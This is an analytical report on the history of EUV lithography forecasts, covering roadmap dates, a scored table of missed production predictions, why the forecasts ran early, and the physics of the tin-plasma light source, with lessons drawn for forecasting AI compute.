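# What the delays in extreme ultraviolet lithography teach about forecasting AI compute

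## Lithography, roadmaps and compute forecasts: the background

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced chips, including the processors that train AI models. Its developers first aimed for production in the mid-2000s. The first products containing EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, after a long run of missed dates, many of them published. Forecasts about AI rely on expectations about chips, so it helps to know how accurate such expectations have been, both for EUV and for the semiconductor industry as a whole.

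### Printing a layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. To pattern a layer, a manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned mask, or reflects light off it, and optics shrink the image onto the wafer. A chemical developer washes away either the exposed or the unexposed resist, depending on its type, and the manufacturer etches the uncovered areas. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) compares this process to developing a photograph. The manufacturer repeats the cycle dozens of times to complete a chip.

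A transistor's area scales with the square of the width of its printed features. If every line and gap shrinks to half its width, a transistor takes up a quarter of the area, so four fit where one did. Each new generation of chips has traditionally shrunk these widths to 0.7 of their previous size, which reduces the area to 0.49 of what it was and so roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in the same space.

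The Rayleigh formula gives the finest feature that a machine can print:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

For a dense pattern of parallel lines, the resolution is the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the resist, the angle of the illumination, and the corrections that engineers draw into the mask. Engineers can lower k1 through years of work, but only to a physical limit of 0.25, according to *CD = k1 • λ / NA*, a short primer from ASML, the Dutch company that is the sole supplier of EUV machines.

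The best machines before EUV used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nm, with a film of water between lens and wafer that raised the numerical aperture to 1.35. At the limit they could print

0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm.

The first EUV machines in production have a numerical aperture of 0.33, which gives

0.25 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 10 nm.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec patterns first logic and DRAM transistors using High-NA litho tools*, they reach 13 nm in practice, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.32. That still fits more than seven times as many features in the same area as 36 nm does.

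A short wavelength alone does not ensure that a machine can print fine features. Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine needs mirrors in a vacuum instead of the lenses used in DUV machines, and early mirror systems gathered little light. CXRO's *EUV Lithography Science*, from a research centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, lists a 2001 research tool with a numerical aperture of 0.1. Its resolution limit was 34 nm, hardly better than water-filled DUV machines later achieved with a wavelength fourteen times as long. A 2004 tool with an aperture of 0.3 had a limit of 11 nm. Anyone who forecast a date for EUV was therefore also forecasting progress in optics and several other parts of the machine.

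A chipmaker can print finer patterns without a finer machine by printing every second line in one pass and the lines between them in a second. Each exposure stays within the machine's limit, but the finished pattern has half the pitch. Splitting one dense layer into several exposures or process steps is called multiple patterning. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's joint 15-year plan, set out how far each version could go. For contact holes, the small openings that connect one layer to another, ITRS's *Lithography* (2015) assigned half-pitches of 50 to 36 nm to double patterning with 193 nm light, and the next smaller sizes to triple or quadruple patterning. Multiple patterning requires more masks and steps and adds chances of error. The lithographer Harry Levinson, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV*,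 calls double patterning "inherently more complex and expensive". But it works, so a delay in a new machine need not delay chips by the same amount.

### What counts as arrival

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a length. Under the definition the industry adopted in 1994, that length was the half-pitch of the tightest layer on any chip, which for years was a layer in DRAM, the main working memory of computers. Processor makers then began to use the names more loosely. In 2003 several announced "90 nm" production of chips whose first metal layer had a half-pitch of 110 to 120 nm. The roadmap's committee asked them about the label and found that it was an average of the half-pitch and the much shorter printed gate of the transistor, according to the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003). Two years later the committee stopped using the word "node". Gargini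 (2023), in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, estimates that the most advanced chips of the day, sold as "3 nm", belonged to a node of about 12 nm by the 1994 definition. A forecast that correctly predicts the "3 nm" label can therefore be wrong about the length by a factor of four.

High-volume manufacturing is the routine production of chips for sale, as distinct from prototypes and pilot lines. Factories move to it gradually, so the roadmap's tables use a fixed definition of "year of production". In the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005), production begins when a first company brings a technology to production and a second follows within three months. Both the process and the product must have passed qualification, which includes the customers' approval to ship and can take up to a year after they receive samples. The glossary in the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) also specifies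 a volume of 10,000 parts a month.

Three features of this definition matter when scoring a forecast against it. It refers to the earliest producers, not the typical factory. It requires two of them, so one company far ahead of its rivals does not count. It also presupposes much earlier work, since suppliers must deliver trial machines two to three years before first production. A roadmap that puts a new kind of lithography in production in 2009 therefore implies a usable trial machine in 2006 or 2007.

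The recorded date of a node depends on how its introduction is defined. In 2001 the committee dated the 250 nm node to 1997 and the 180 nm node to 1999, and on that trend it moved the 130 nm node up to 2001. Two years later it made customer approval an explicit condition and asked DRAM makers for their dates again, and they gave 1998, 2000 and 2002. The 250 and 180 nm nodes had already been introduced when the committee drew up the 2001 edition, so their one-year shifts come entirely from the way of counting. The gap is larger for EUV. Gargini dates its introduction into manufacturing to 2017, two years before the first products that VerWey counts. A forecast error of a year or two may therefore be weak evidence about the forecaster's skill, unlike an error of five or ten years.

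### Who wrote the roadmaps

The roadmaps grew out of a 1991 workshop, co-sponsored by a US government advisory committee, on whether American firms could make a one-gigabit memory chip by 2000, about a generation ahead of expectations. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of US chipmakers, took over the work, and a group under Gordon Moore of Intel widened it into a plan for semiconductor technology as a whole. Spencer and Seidel describe the process in *International Technology Roadmaps*. Eleven working groups, on lithography, wiring, packaging and other topics, circulated drafts among their members. Then about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas, in November 1992 and settled their disagreements.

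The result was the first National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS), which covered the 15 years to 2007. New editions followed in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the Americans invited the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the NTRS became the ITRS, with a full edition every two years and corrections in between. It ran until 2015. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), began in 2016 under the IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, and is still published.

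By 2005 the ITRS had 1,288 contributors, 53 percent of them from chipmakers and 20 percent from suppliers of equipment and materials. Most of the people who set the dates for new lithography machines therefore worked for the companies that would buy them. They had reason to want the machines early, but less direct knowledge than the suppliers of what was delaying them.

A central committee first drew up overall tables, with the half-pitch for each future year in the top rows. The working groups then derived the requirements for their own fields, such as wafer flatness, lens sharpness and defect limits. If the committee moved a top row forward by a year, the rows that depended on it moved too by default. Many of a roadmap's thousands of dated numbers therefore depend on a single assumption about how fast the half-pitch will shrink, so they are not independent forecasts.

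That assumption came from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. In 1994 the organisers took the rate to be a fourfold increase every three years and extended it to 2010. Many experts doubted that this could last, but Spencer and Seidel report that the experts could not agree on when or how the slowdown would come, so the organisers kept the trend. That was a reasonable way to settle the question in a meeting but a worse way to make a forecast, because it lets a group publish a forecast with no slowdown even when nearly all its members expect one and disagree only about the date.

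### Targets, requirements and predictions

A date in such a table could mean at least three things: what the industry wanted, what it would need to keep to Moore's Law, or what the contributors expected. The ITRS mixed all three, often on the same page. In the 2005 edition, the foreword promised to predict the industry's main trends, and a note under the tables called the dates "current best estimates". A few pages on, the committee wrote that the roadmap was "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should go. Its example was the move to larger, 450 mm wafers, which it had scheduled for 2012. The committee took that date from an economic model and meant it to make the working groups start on the technical problems.

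The committee also pulled the dates forward on purpose, to offset what it saw as the groups' tendency to grow conservative about their own fields. It described its overall tables as a "top-down business incentive", a phrase Allan repeats in *Semiconductor Technology ITRS Roadmap*.

The tables were colour-coded, which gave some protection against misreading. White meant that manufacturable solutions existed, and yellow meant that engineers knew of one and were confident it would be ready in time. Red meant that nobody knew of one, and the industry called a block of red cells the "Red Brick Wall". A red number might come true late or never, and the committee said in 2005 that it was only a warning, not a target. The colours could change as the technology did. The lithography group of the IRDS (2020) coded sizes within reach of one EUV exposure white and those that needed EUV double patterning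 yellow, because factories already used both EUV and double patterning in volume and only the cost of combining them was in doubt.

This report scores the roadmap dates as predictions because investors, suppliers and outside forecasters treat a published date as the likely one. The committee itself thought the targets were reasonable guidelines for forecasting wherever a solution or an acceptable workaround was known, which excludes the red cells. The organisers of the successor roadmap, the IRDS, express fewer reservations and call it "a set of predictions", although the summary of the lithography chapter in the IRDS (2024) still refers to predictions and requirements in neighbouring sentences. Missing a red date did not break a promise by the people who wrote it down, but the date was still wrong for anyone who planned around it.

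We can't tell from this history whether to expect a roadmap's dates to be too early or too late. Delays are likely when a committee has moved up the dates for machines that nobody yet knows how to build. But the committee remarked in 2003 that companies treated its numbers as targets to beat and soon made many of them obsolete. Where solutions were known and companies were racing each other, progress might well come sooner than the committee predicted.

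### From chips to AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach some level of ability. Forecasters often build one from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model (roughly the number of chips, times their usable speed, times the length of the run). They estimate how much training compute the ability would require, project how much developers will be able to buy each year, and find the year when developers can buy enough. The projection depends on how much developers will spend and on price-performance, the computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, so it requires an assumption about future chips. Suppose an ability needs 100 times today's training compute and spending stays flat. If price-performance doubles every two years, the wait is about 13 years; if it doubles every three, about 20. If developers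 also multiply their spending by ten, the waits fall to about 7 and 10 years. An error about hardware can therefore shift the forecast by years, though the shift is smaller when more of the growth comes from spending. The supply of chipmaking machines also limits how many chips developers can buy, however much they spend.

One way to check such an assumption is to judge whether each step it depends on is plausible. Another is reference class forecasting, which goes back to work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. The forecaster sets aside the details of the new case and looks at how similar past cases (the reference class) turned out. If comparable projects typically took 50% longer than planned, the forecaster would expect a project planned for four years to take six. The spread of past outcomes shows how uncertain that estimate is. The method guards against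 the common mistake of imagining each step going well and forgetting obstacles that nobody has thought of.

The weak point of reference class forecasting is the choice of class. EUV could belong to a class of new lithography methods, semiconductor forecasts, or large engineering projects in general, and each might give a different correction. EUV is also memorable because it was so late. A class of famous delays will suggest that technologies arrive later than forecast, whether or not they usually do, so the class also needs less famous cases, including technologies that arrived on time and those that never arrived. Finally, the EUV dates concern a single machine, whereas a forecast for AI compute concerns a total. Many technologies contribute to that total, and one can sometimes substitute for another.

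The evidence has to show how often forecasts that gave dates for chip technology were wrong, by how much, and in which direction. It also has to show whether any pattern in those errors carries over from the machines that print chips to the amount of computing that AI developers will have.

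## The record of forecast dates for EUV production

### From the first images to the first products

In 1984 Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, began studying whether mirrors could focus soft X-rays well enough to print chips. When he presented his first results to the Japan Society of Applied Physics in 1986, the audience doubted that he had formed an image that way. The same year, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed similar work to the US government. According to VerWey, the reviewers replied that features of 0.1 micrometres "would never be needed" in silicon chips. The industry's 2001 roadmap projected a half-pitch of that size for 2003.

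American national laboratories began working on the idea in 1988, and in 1996 Sandia National Laboratories made the first working device patterned with it. By then its supporters had renamed the technique "extreme ultraviolet", partly to distinguish it from an older X-ray method that was failing. The US Department of Energy funded a national programme from 1994, then withdrew during budget cuts. Intel paid to keep the researchers together and in 1997 led the founding of EUV LLC, a consortium of chipmakers that hired three national laboratories to develop the technology. When Intel announced the consortium, it put the investment at $250 million over three years. In 1998 Japan started its own programme, ASET, and Europe started EUCLIDES. ASML led EUCLIDES and also joined EUV LLC in 1999.

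EUV LLC finished a prototype, the Engineering Test Stand, in 2001 and closed in 2004. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State, and in 2008 the New York centre used one to make the first EUV test chips. In 2010 ASML delivered a preproduction machine to the Korean chipmaker Samsung. ASML's Japanese rivals gave up on EUV, Canon in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. Development had left ASML short of cash, and in 2012 it sold shares to its largest customers to pay for the remaining work. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC committed $1 billion each. ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013, and Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products with EUV-made chips in 2019.

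ASML's prototypes came 20 years after Kinoshita's talk. The preproduction machine followed four years later, the production machine three years after that, and the first products after another six.

### Dates of need and dates of delivery

Some published dates are for when chipmakers would need EUV, others for when a machine would be delivered, and others for when chipmakers would use EUV to make chips for sale. These dates were far apart, so each forecast has to be scored against the event it was about.

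The industry roadmap of the mid-1990s called for a new kind of lithography in high-volume manufacturing by 2005, if chips were to keep to Moore's Law. Experts of that decade expected chipmakers to replace 193 nm light by 2006, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography Shootout Leaves One Technology Standing*. Engineers then found ways to stretch DUV, and the roadmap's lithography group kept moving its limit. In 2001 the ITRS group thought DUV and its optical successors would fall short at the 45 nm node, due in 2010. In 2003 the ITRS group moved that to the 32 nm node, due in 2013. By 2007 the ITRS group expected optical lithography to last through 32 nm, which put the need at 22 nm in 2016. The date of need had moved 11 years in about 12.

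Those revisions reflect how well DUV did, and would have been just as large if EUV had been ready early. But people who promoted EUV tended to base their production dates on when the industry would need it. When the EUV LLC consortium showed its prototype, its programme director, Chuck Gwyn, gave 2005 as the target for widespread manufacturing. Semiconductor Digest's *Extreme ultraviolet lithography prototype unveiled* adds that this was roughly when forecasters expected optical lithography to reach its physical limits. The year an industry will need a machine is poor evidence of when engineers will finish building it, even if it is a reasonable target for them.

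Delivery dates, at least, came from engineering plans. EUV LLC aimed to have a factory-ready machine "on the floor in 2004". Each of the three consortia had allowed three years for a first phase of research and at least three more to develop a commercial machine. Counting from 1997, the earliest finish was 2003, so the 2004 target left about a year of slack if development took the minimum three years.

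How far EUV LLC missed its 2004 target depends on what kind of machine the target meant. In August 2004 Intel (2004) announced that it had installed "the world's first commercial EUV lithography tool", but it described the installation as the step from research into development, which was still far from production. VerWey describes the 2004 target once as a "fab-ready" system and once as an alpha tool, a first prototype for customers. ASML's 2006 shipments came two years late if the target was an alpha tool, but the delay was nine years if it was a production machine.

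Later forecasts of when machines would arrive were no more accurate. In March 2001 Intel expected beta machines, the second round of prototypes, by 2003 and manufacturing machines by 2005. ASML's preproduction machine, the closest equivalent to a beta, came in 2010, seven years late, and its production machine came in 2013, eight years late. In the mid-2000s ASML, Nikon and Canon were promising customers production-ready machines by 2009. Only ASML ever delivered one, four years after that date.

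A forecaster who got the delivery date right could still have missed production by years. Under the assumptions in the notes to the roadmap's tables, machines, resists and masks for manufacturing would be available one year before first production. For EUV, six years passed between the first production machine and the first products. Many of the forecasters overlooked this interval. It accounts for most of the error in the ITRS lithography group's 2011 forecast, which put mass production in 2014. ASML shipped a production machine in 2013, a year before that date. Production then slipped five years while engineers raised the power and reliability of machines that customers already had.

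### Dates of production

The earliest forecasts for EUV production came with the founding of EUV LLC. Intel hoped to have the technology in factories early in the next decade. In a report on the new consortium, the Dutch trade paper Computable wrote that factories with EUV equipment would make their first chips in 2007.

Forecasters were most confident in 2001, when the prototype worked. Besides Gwyn's forecast of widespread manufacturing in 2005, Intel predicted that EUV would be the dominant production technology before the end of the decade. A month later Intel expected processors built with EUV to reach 10 GHz in 2005 or 2006. *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-making Machine*, a press release from Sandia National Laboratories, described a more modest next step, in which the partners would spend a year refining the technology so that suppliers could start on the prototype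 of a commercial machine. By February 2003 Intel planned to begin pilot production in 2007 or 2008. Halfhill (2003) reported Intel's claim that it would be the first company to mass-produce processors with EUV, but Samsung and TSMC did so before it.

The ITRS roadmap's lithography group hedged more. In 2001 it thought that a successor to optical lithography might appear by 2007, at the 65 nm node, and would be necessary in 2010. EUV was one of several candidates, alongside electron-beam projection. In 2003 the group wrote that a successor might appear at the 45 nm node in 2010, "although more likely later", and listed EUV first among its options for 2013. It initially left EUV off the chart for 2010 and added it in a correction, which suggests that it had little confidence in that date. From 2005 the group listed its options in order of probability. That year it thought EUV was possible in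 2010 and more likely in 2013. In 2007 it moved both dates back by a full node, to 2013 and 2016, and ranked double patterning with DUV ahead of EUV for 2013.

In 2011 the ITRS group forecast EUV production in 2014, but only "if all of the infrastructures are ready", and it named multiple patterning as the fallback. In 2015 it projected that machines with enough throughput would be ready in time for "7 nm" processors in 2018, again with conditions. ASML had to raise the share of time its machines were available from under 60 percent to over 70 percent by early 2016, and chipmakers had to show defect levels close to those of manufacturing within the same year. The group also predicted that factories would use EUV first for contact holes and similar patterns. The IRDS group confirmed in 2020 that the ITRS group had been right about the node and the layers.

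A better-known series of forecast dates comes from Wally Rhines, then head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics. In an after-dinner speech, he recalled that in 2003 the industry had predicted EUV for 2009, in 2005 for 2011, and in 2006 for 2013. Paul McLellan, who was in the audience, wrote up the series for SemiWiki and added that the date had since moved to 2015. Rhines was trying to amuse his listeners, and McLellan doubted that EUV would ever work economically, so these may be especially bad forecasts. The predicted dates are somewhat earlier than those the roadmap group thought likely in the same years, but no earlier than Intel was planning.

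*EUV Lithography Development and Research Challenges for the 22 nm Half-pitch* (Wurm, 2009) reported that the most aggressive chipmakers were aiming for pilot lines in 2011 or 2012 and high-volume manufacturing in 2013 or 2014. Also in 2009, Vivek Bakshi, who had left the industry research consortium SEMATECH to run workshops on EUV, bet on mass production by 2014. In February 2015 ASML was confident that high-volume use would begin to ramp up in late 2016, according to *EUV bet settled as source powers climb* (2015), and Bakshi moved his own date to 2016.

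The table scores these forecasts. The slip is how many years the date moved from the same forecaster's previous one. The wait ratio is the actual time from the forecast to the event, divided by the time the forecast predicted. The event is the first products in 2019 for production forecasts, and ASML's 2013 production machine for machine forecasts. The roadmap rows use the date the group thought more likely.

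| Made | By | Event | Date given | Slip | Years given / taken | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | EUV LLC | Factory-ready machine | 2004 | – | 7 / 16 | 2.3 |
| 1997 | Computable | First EUV-made chips | 2007 | – | 10 / 22 | 2.2 |
| 2001 | Intel | Manufacturing machines | 2005 | – | 4 / 12 | 3.0 |
| 2001 | Gwyn | Widespread manufacturing | 2005 | – | 4 / 18 | 4.5 |
| 2001 | ITRS | Production | 2010 | – | 9 / 18 | 2.0 |
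| 2003 | Rhines's series | Production | 2009 | – | 6 / 16 | 2.7 |
| 2003 | ITRS | Production | 2013 | 3 | 10 / 16 | 1.6 |
| 2005 | Rhines's series | Production | 2011 | 2 | 6 / 14 | 2.3 |
| 2005 | ITRS | Production | 2013 | 0 | 8 / 14 | 1.8 |
| 2006 | Rhines's series | Production | 2013 | 2 | 7 / 13 | 1.9 |
| 2007 | ITRS | Production | 2016 | 3 | 9 / 12 | 1.3 |
| 2009 | Wurm | High-volume manufacturing | 2013/14 | – | 4.5 / 10 | 2.2 |
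| 2009 | Bakshi | Mass production | 2014 | – | 5 / 10 | 2.0 |
| 2011 | ITRS | Mass production | 2014 | −2 | 3 / 8 | 2.7 |
| 2015 | ASML | Start of volume ramp | late 2016 | – | 1.75 / 4.35 | 2.5 |
| 2015 | ITRS | "7 nm" production | 2018 | 3 to 4 | 3 / 4 | 1.3 |

Whole years are too coarse for ASML's forecast, so in its row the periods run from February 2015 to November 2016 and from February 2015 to the middle of 2019. The length of the last slip depends on whether "2014" in the previous edition meant the start or the end of that year.

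All 14 production forecasts were too early. The median wait ratio is 2.1, and the average miss is between six and seven years. The misses shrank from 12 and 14 years for the worst early forecasts to one year for the last, mostly because later forecasts looked less far ahead, and the ratios barely improved. When ASML forecast its own machine less than two years ahead, it was off by a larger factor than the roadmap group had been in 2001.

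The results also depend on which event counts as EUV production. With Gargini's date of 2017, the median ratio falls to 1.7 and the last roadmap forecast is a year too late. The other 13 are still too early.

The roadmap group did better than the rest, with a median ratio of 1.7 against 2.3 for everyone else in the table. Its better score comes from the dates it called "more likely", which were the most accurate part of its forecasts. If one instead scores the years it gave for a "possible" successor, its forecasts from 2001 to 2007 have ratios between 2.0 and 3.0, no better than those of the promoters.

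### A year per year, or twice as long

McLellan called his column "EUV Slips a Year Per Year…Or More". Taken literally, the title means that the promised wait never shrinks, so EUV is always about six years off. A different rule is that the true wait is a constant multiple of the promised one. If the multiple is two, forecasters promise six years when twelve remain and three years when six remain, and the promised date slips by half a year per year until the machine arrives.

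One can test both rules by fitting each to the promised waits in the 14 production forecasts. The best constant wait is 6.2 years, with a root mean square error of 2.6 years. The best multiple is 2.1, with an error of 1.8 years, so the constant multiple fits better over the whole record.

The multiple did not fit the nine forecasts made up to 2007 any better than the constant wait did. It misses by 2.2 years, and the constant wait by 1.9. The roadmap group's date moved six years, from 2010 to 2016, in the six years between its 2001 and 2007 editions, and Rhines's dates moved four years in three. McLellan's joke described this early record accurately. In the eight years after 2007, the roadmap date moved by only two years, and the two rules diverge over that period.

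Forecasters cannot calculate the wait ratio until the technology arrives, and in 2007 the dates for EUV looked like those for lithography with 157 nm light. In Rhines's series, the forecast for 157 nm lithography slipped from 2007 to 2009, just as EUV's slipped from 2009 to 2011, and then the industry dropped 157 nm. Two or three slips in a row were good evidence that the next date was too early, but they did not show whether a machine would take twice as long or the industry would abandon it.

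In hindsight, doubling every forecast wait works well. It puts ten of the 14 forecasts within two years of 2019, compared with only one before doubling. But the rule is rough, and among the other four forecasts, Gwyn's 2005 becomes 2009, ten years early, while the date the roadmap gave in 2007 becomes 2025, six years late. The factor of two also comes from the same forecasts it corrects. Those forecasts amount to far fewer than 14 independent tests, because they share an outcome and most of the forecasters read each other's work and relied on the same few suppliers.

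### How the sceptics did

In 2005 several researchers declared EUV "headed for failure", and a keynote speaker at a conference predicted that no one would ever print a wafer for profit with it. They had good reason to doubt it because, according to VerWey, the light source, defect-free masks, the protection of masks in use, the lifetime of the optics and the resist were all unsolved problems. Samsung and TSMC proved the speaker wrong 14 years later, but the prediction would now look correct if chipmakers had given up on EUV in 2012.

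Chris Mack, a well-known lithographer and critic of EUV, made a bolder forecast by setting a date. In 2009 he bet Bakshi his Lotus sports car that no papers on EUV would be submitted to the field's main conference for 2011. IEEE Spectrum's *I believe in EUVL, I do I do!* records the wording of his side. Researchers kept submitting papers, so Mack lost within two years. Bakshi lost when 2014 passed without mass production. In February 2015 the two agreed that both had been wrong, and each promised $1,000 to a fund that helps students attend the conference.

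Neither man had bet that the industry would miss 2014 and keep working on EUV, which is what happened. Mack was right that the talks he heard were too hopeful, but he wrongly inferred that chipmakers would soon lose patience. By 2015 his explanation for their persistence was that they had no decent alternative and were committed to shorter wavelengths as the way to continue Moore's Law. That explanation would have been more useful in 2009, since it concerns the customers' options rather than the state of the machine. SemiWiki reports that Lars Liebmann, another lithographer, had remarked that X-ray lithography was further advanced when its developers gave up on it than EUV was when he spoke. The comparison may well have been fair, but the industry had other methods to turn to when it dropped X-rays, and far fewer by the time EUV was in trouble.

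A more useful doubt came from Intel, which had spent more on EUV than any other chipmaker. In a 2009 keynote, an Intel engineer, Sivakumar, said that EUV and more DUV patterning were equally likely for the "15 nm" chips due in 2013. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Fellow Gunshy About EUV Future* reports that he would not commit further when Mack pressed him. EUV was not ready, so he had given even odds to the outcome that occurred. His is the only forecast here that included a probability, which Intel's public dates in 2001 had lacked.

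### Why the dates stayed early

If forecasters had made honest errors and learned from them, their dates would sometimes have been too early and sometimes too late. Fourteen misses in the same direction need another explanation, and there are several in the record.

Mack attributed the optimistic forecasts to the need for money. He told IEEE Spectrum that EUV's supporters tended to gloss over problems because they feared that open doubts would deprive it of the resources it needed. Mack had bet a car that EUV would fail, so his account calls for caution, but Bakshi, who took the other side of the bet, agreed with him that suppliers' talks glossed over problems. Bakshi kept industry presentations off the stage at his workshop and moved them to the poster session. Funding was also insecure. The US government withdrew from the national programme in the 1990s, the semiconductor slump of 2001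 cut research budgets, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended its lithography programme in 2005 after spending about $1 billion over 14 years. Each interruption delayed the work, and no engineering schedule had allowed for them.

Suppliers had a second reason to name early dates. ASML and Nikon were taking orders for EUV machines years before they could build them, at prices of $15 million to $20 million in 2001. By 2010 the price was $120 million. A customer who expected the machine in 2019 would probably not have ordered one in 2001, and might have put the money into alternatives. But buyers were just as hopeful. Intel published some of the earliest dates in the record and backed them with investments. It bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep Nikon committed to EUV, and invested $20 million in Cymer, which developed light sources.

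To use an EUV machine, Intel also needed masks, resists and inspection equipment from other companies, all at about the same time. A mask supplier who expected the machine to be late had reason to wait, and if enough suppliers waited, they would cause the delay they expected. A shared early date could get everyone started even if it was inaccurate. According to Sandia National Laboratories, EUV LLC dealt with more than 40 US companies for this reason. The roadmap group wrote repeatedly that the industry could not afford to develop several technologies at once and had to agree on one or two.

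The same dependence makes a forecast date likely to be too early even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Suppose that production requires five things (a light source, optics, masks, a resist and a reliable machine) and that each has an 80 percent chance of being ready by a given year. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five will be ready is only 33 percent (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A forecaster who hears "probably" from five groups of specialists will tend to report that production will probably start on time. The ITRS group's lists of problems fit this account. In 2011 the group named the light source, mask defects and the resist as the chief obstacles, in that order, and remarked that they had been so for more than five years. It named the same three in 2015.

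Early dates were also more likely to be publicized. Wurm's date of 2013 or 2014 was the target of the "most aggressive" manufacturers, and the roadmap's production years likewise referred to the first producers. Companies with later plans seldom announce them, so anyone who collects published dates gets the earliest plans in the industry. These dates would still correctly predict first production if the leaders kept to their plans, but when many companies plan under uncertainty, the company with the earliest date is often the one that has most underestimated the work.

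It is harder to say how much of the delay was a choice. VerWey reports that the success of DUV had made EUV less urgent by the early 2000s. In *Intel Puts Chipmaking Technique on the Fast Track*, Dave Cavanaugh, an analyst at the research firm Semico, said the industry was delaying any new technology that would force manufacturers to change their ways. If so, a few years of the delay reflect a decision to wait, and a forecast of how fast engineers could have built the machine under pressure should be judged less harshly. This argument is strongest for the years up to about 2007, when the date the industry would need EUV and the date of production were both slipping by roughly a year every year.

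In 2011 the roadmap group wrote that chipmakers had to introduce a successor to optical lithography at the 22 nm half-pitch, which it expected in 2013. The three leading chipmakers committed $6 billion in 2012 and received the first production EUV machine in 2013. Even with the need, the money and the machine, they did not sell a chip made with EUV until 2019.

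## Light source power: what was promised and what was delivered

The production machines that ASML shipped in 2013 could print fine enough patterns, but too slowly, because too little light reached the wafer. Engineers track this problem through source power, the watts of EUV light that a source delivers into the scanner's optics. Suppliers published dated targets for source power and, later, results, so one can score these forecasts more exactly than forecasts of "production".

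### How the source makes light

DUV machines use light directly from an ultraviolet laser, whereas an EUV source uses an infrared laser to heat tin until the tin emits light at 13.5 nm. Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues at ASML, which had bought the source maker Cymer in 2013, described the design in the 2017 paper *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*.

A generator forces molten tin through a nozzle, and the jet breaks into about five million drops a second. These merge in flight, about 100 at a time, into 50,000 larger drops a second. Each larger drop is about 30 micrometres across and travels at about 75 metres per second, 1.5 mm behind the previous one. It must stay within two micrometres of its path.

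A weak laser pulse, the pre-pulse, first spreads the droplet to about the width of the main laser beam. The main pulse, from a carbon dioxide laser of more than 20 kilowatts that typically stands on the floor below, then turns the tin into plasma. Plasma is a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, in this case up to 13 each according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. It emits a broad range of wavelengths, including 13.5 nm. A large curved mirror, the collector, catches the light from one side of the plasma and focuses it through a small opening into the scanner. Engineers measure source power at this opening, called the intermediate focus.

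The carbon dioxide laser is well suited to producing EUV light because of its long wavelength. Laser light penetrates a plasma only up to a critical density, which falls with the square of the wavelength. At 10.6 micrometres, ten times the wavelength of a common solid-state laser, the light deposits its energy where the plasma is 100 times less dense, and a less dense plasma reabsorbs less of the EUV light it emits. *Review of the present technology of the radiation source* (Endo, 2010), a lecture at the German accelerator laboratory DESY, reports that 2.5 to 4.5 percent of the laser energy becomes usable EUV light with a carbon dioxide laser, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 percent with the solid-state laser. Researchers measured both ranges on solid plates of tin.

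### Losses and breakdowns

In the best sources of 2016, the conversion efficiency, or the share of laser energy that becomes usable EUV light, was about 5 percent. The collector catches only part of that light and gas in the chamber absorbs some of the rest, so more than 20 kilowatts of laser power yields 200 W at the intermediate focus. Inside the scanner, the light then bounces off about ten mirrors, each of which reflects at most about 70 percent. At 67 percent each, ten reflections leave 0.67^10 ≈ 0.018, or less than 2 percent. After further losses, 200 W from the source becomes about 0.55 W at the wafer. Customers estimated that a machine in full production would draw some 1.5 megawatts of electricity, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading Chipmakers Eye EUV Lithography to Save Moore's Law*.

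Each exploding droplet also throws tin at the collector, an expensive mirror that has to stay extremely smooth. Cymer filled the chamber with hydrogen, which slows the fast ions and reacts with deposited tin to form a gas that pumps can remove. But that gas breaks down when it touches tin-covered surfaces and redeposits some of the tin. The hydrogen also absorbs 20 to 30 percent of the EUV light, a loss engineers accept. In mid-2011 a collector lasted about a week. By 2017 collectors had survived more than 100 billion pulses, exceeding the 80 billion that scanner makers had specified in 2005 for a year of use. But the scanner makers had assumed 7,000 to 10,000 pulses a second. At 50,000 a second, 100 billion pulses take 23 days of continuous firing.

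The tin droplets also caused problems. EE Journal (2012) reports that nozzles clogged at start-up, so Cymer left the tin running even when the source was idle. The plasma from one droplet could distort the next, and a stronger source made this worse, so engineers had to speed up the droplets to space them further apart. In the first sources at customers' sites, each droplet also served as one of the laser's mirrors. When it crossed the focus, it completed the laser cavity, and the stored energy discharged onto it. This timed the pulse precisely, but stray reflections drained the amplifiers early, and engineers could not control the pulse's shape. New Electronics' *Is the industry's patience with EUV running out?* reports that in 2014 a misaligned laser damaged parts of a machine that TSMC had just received.

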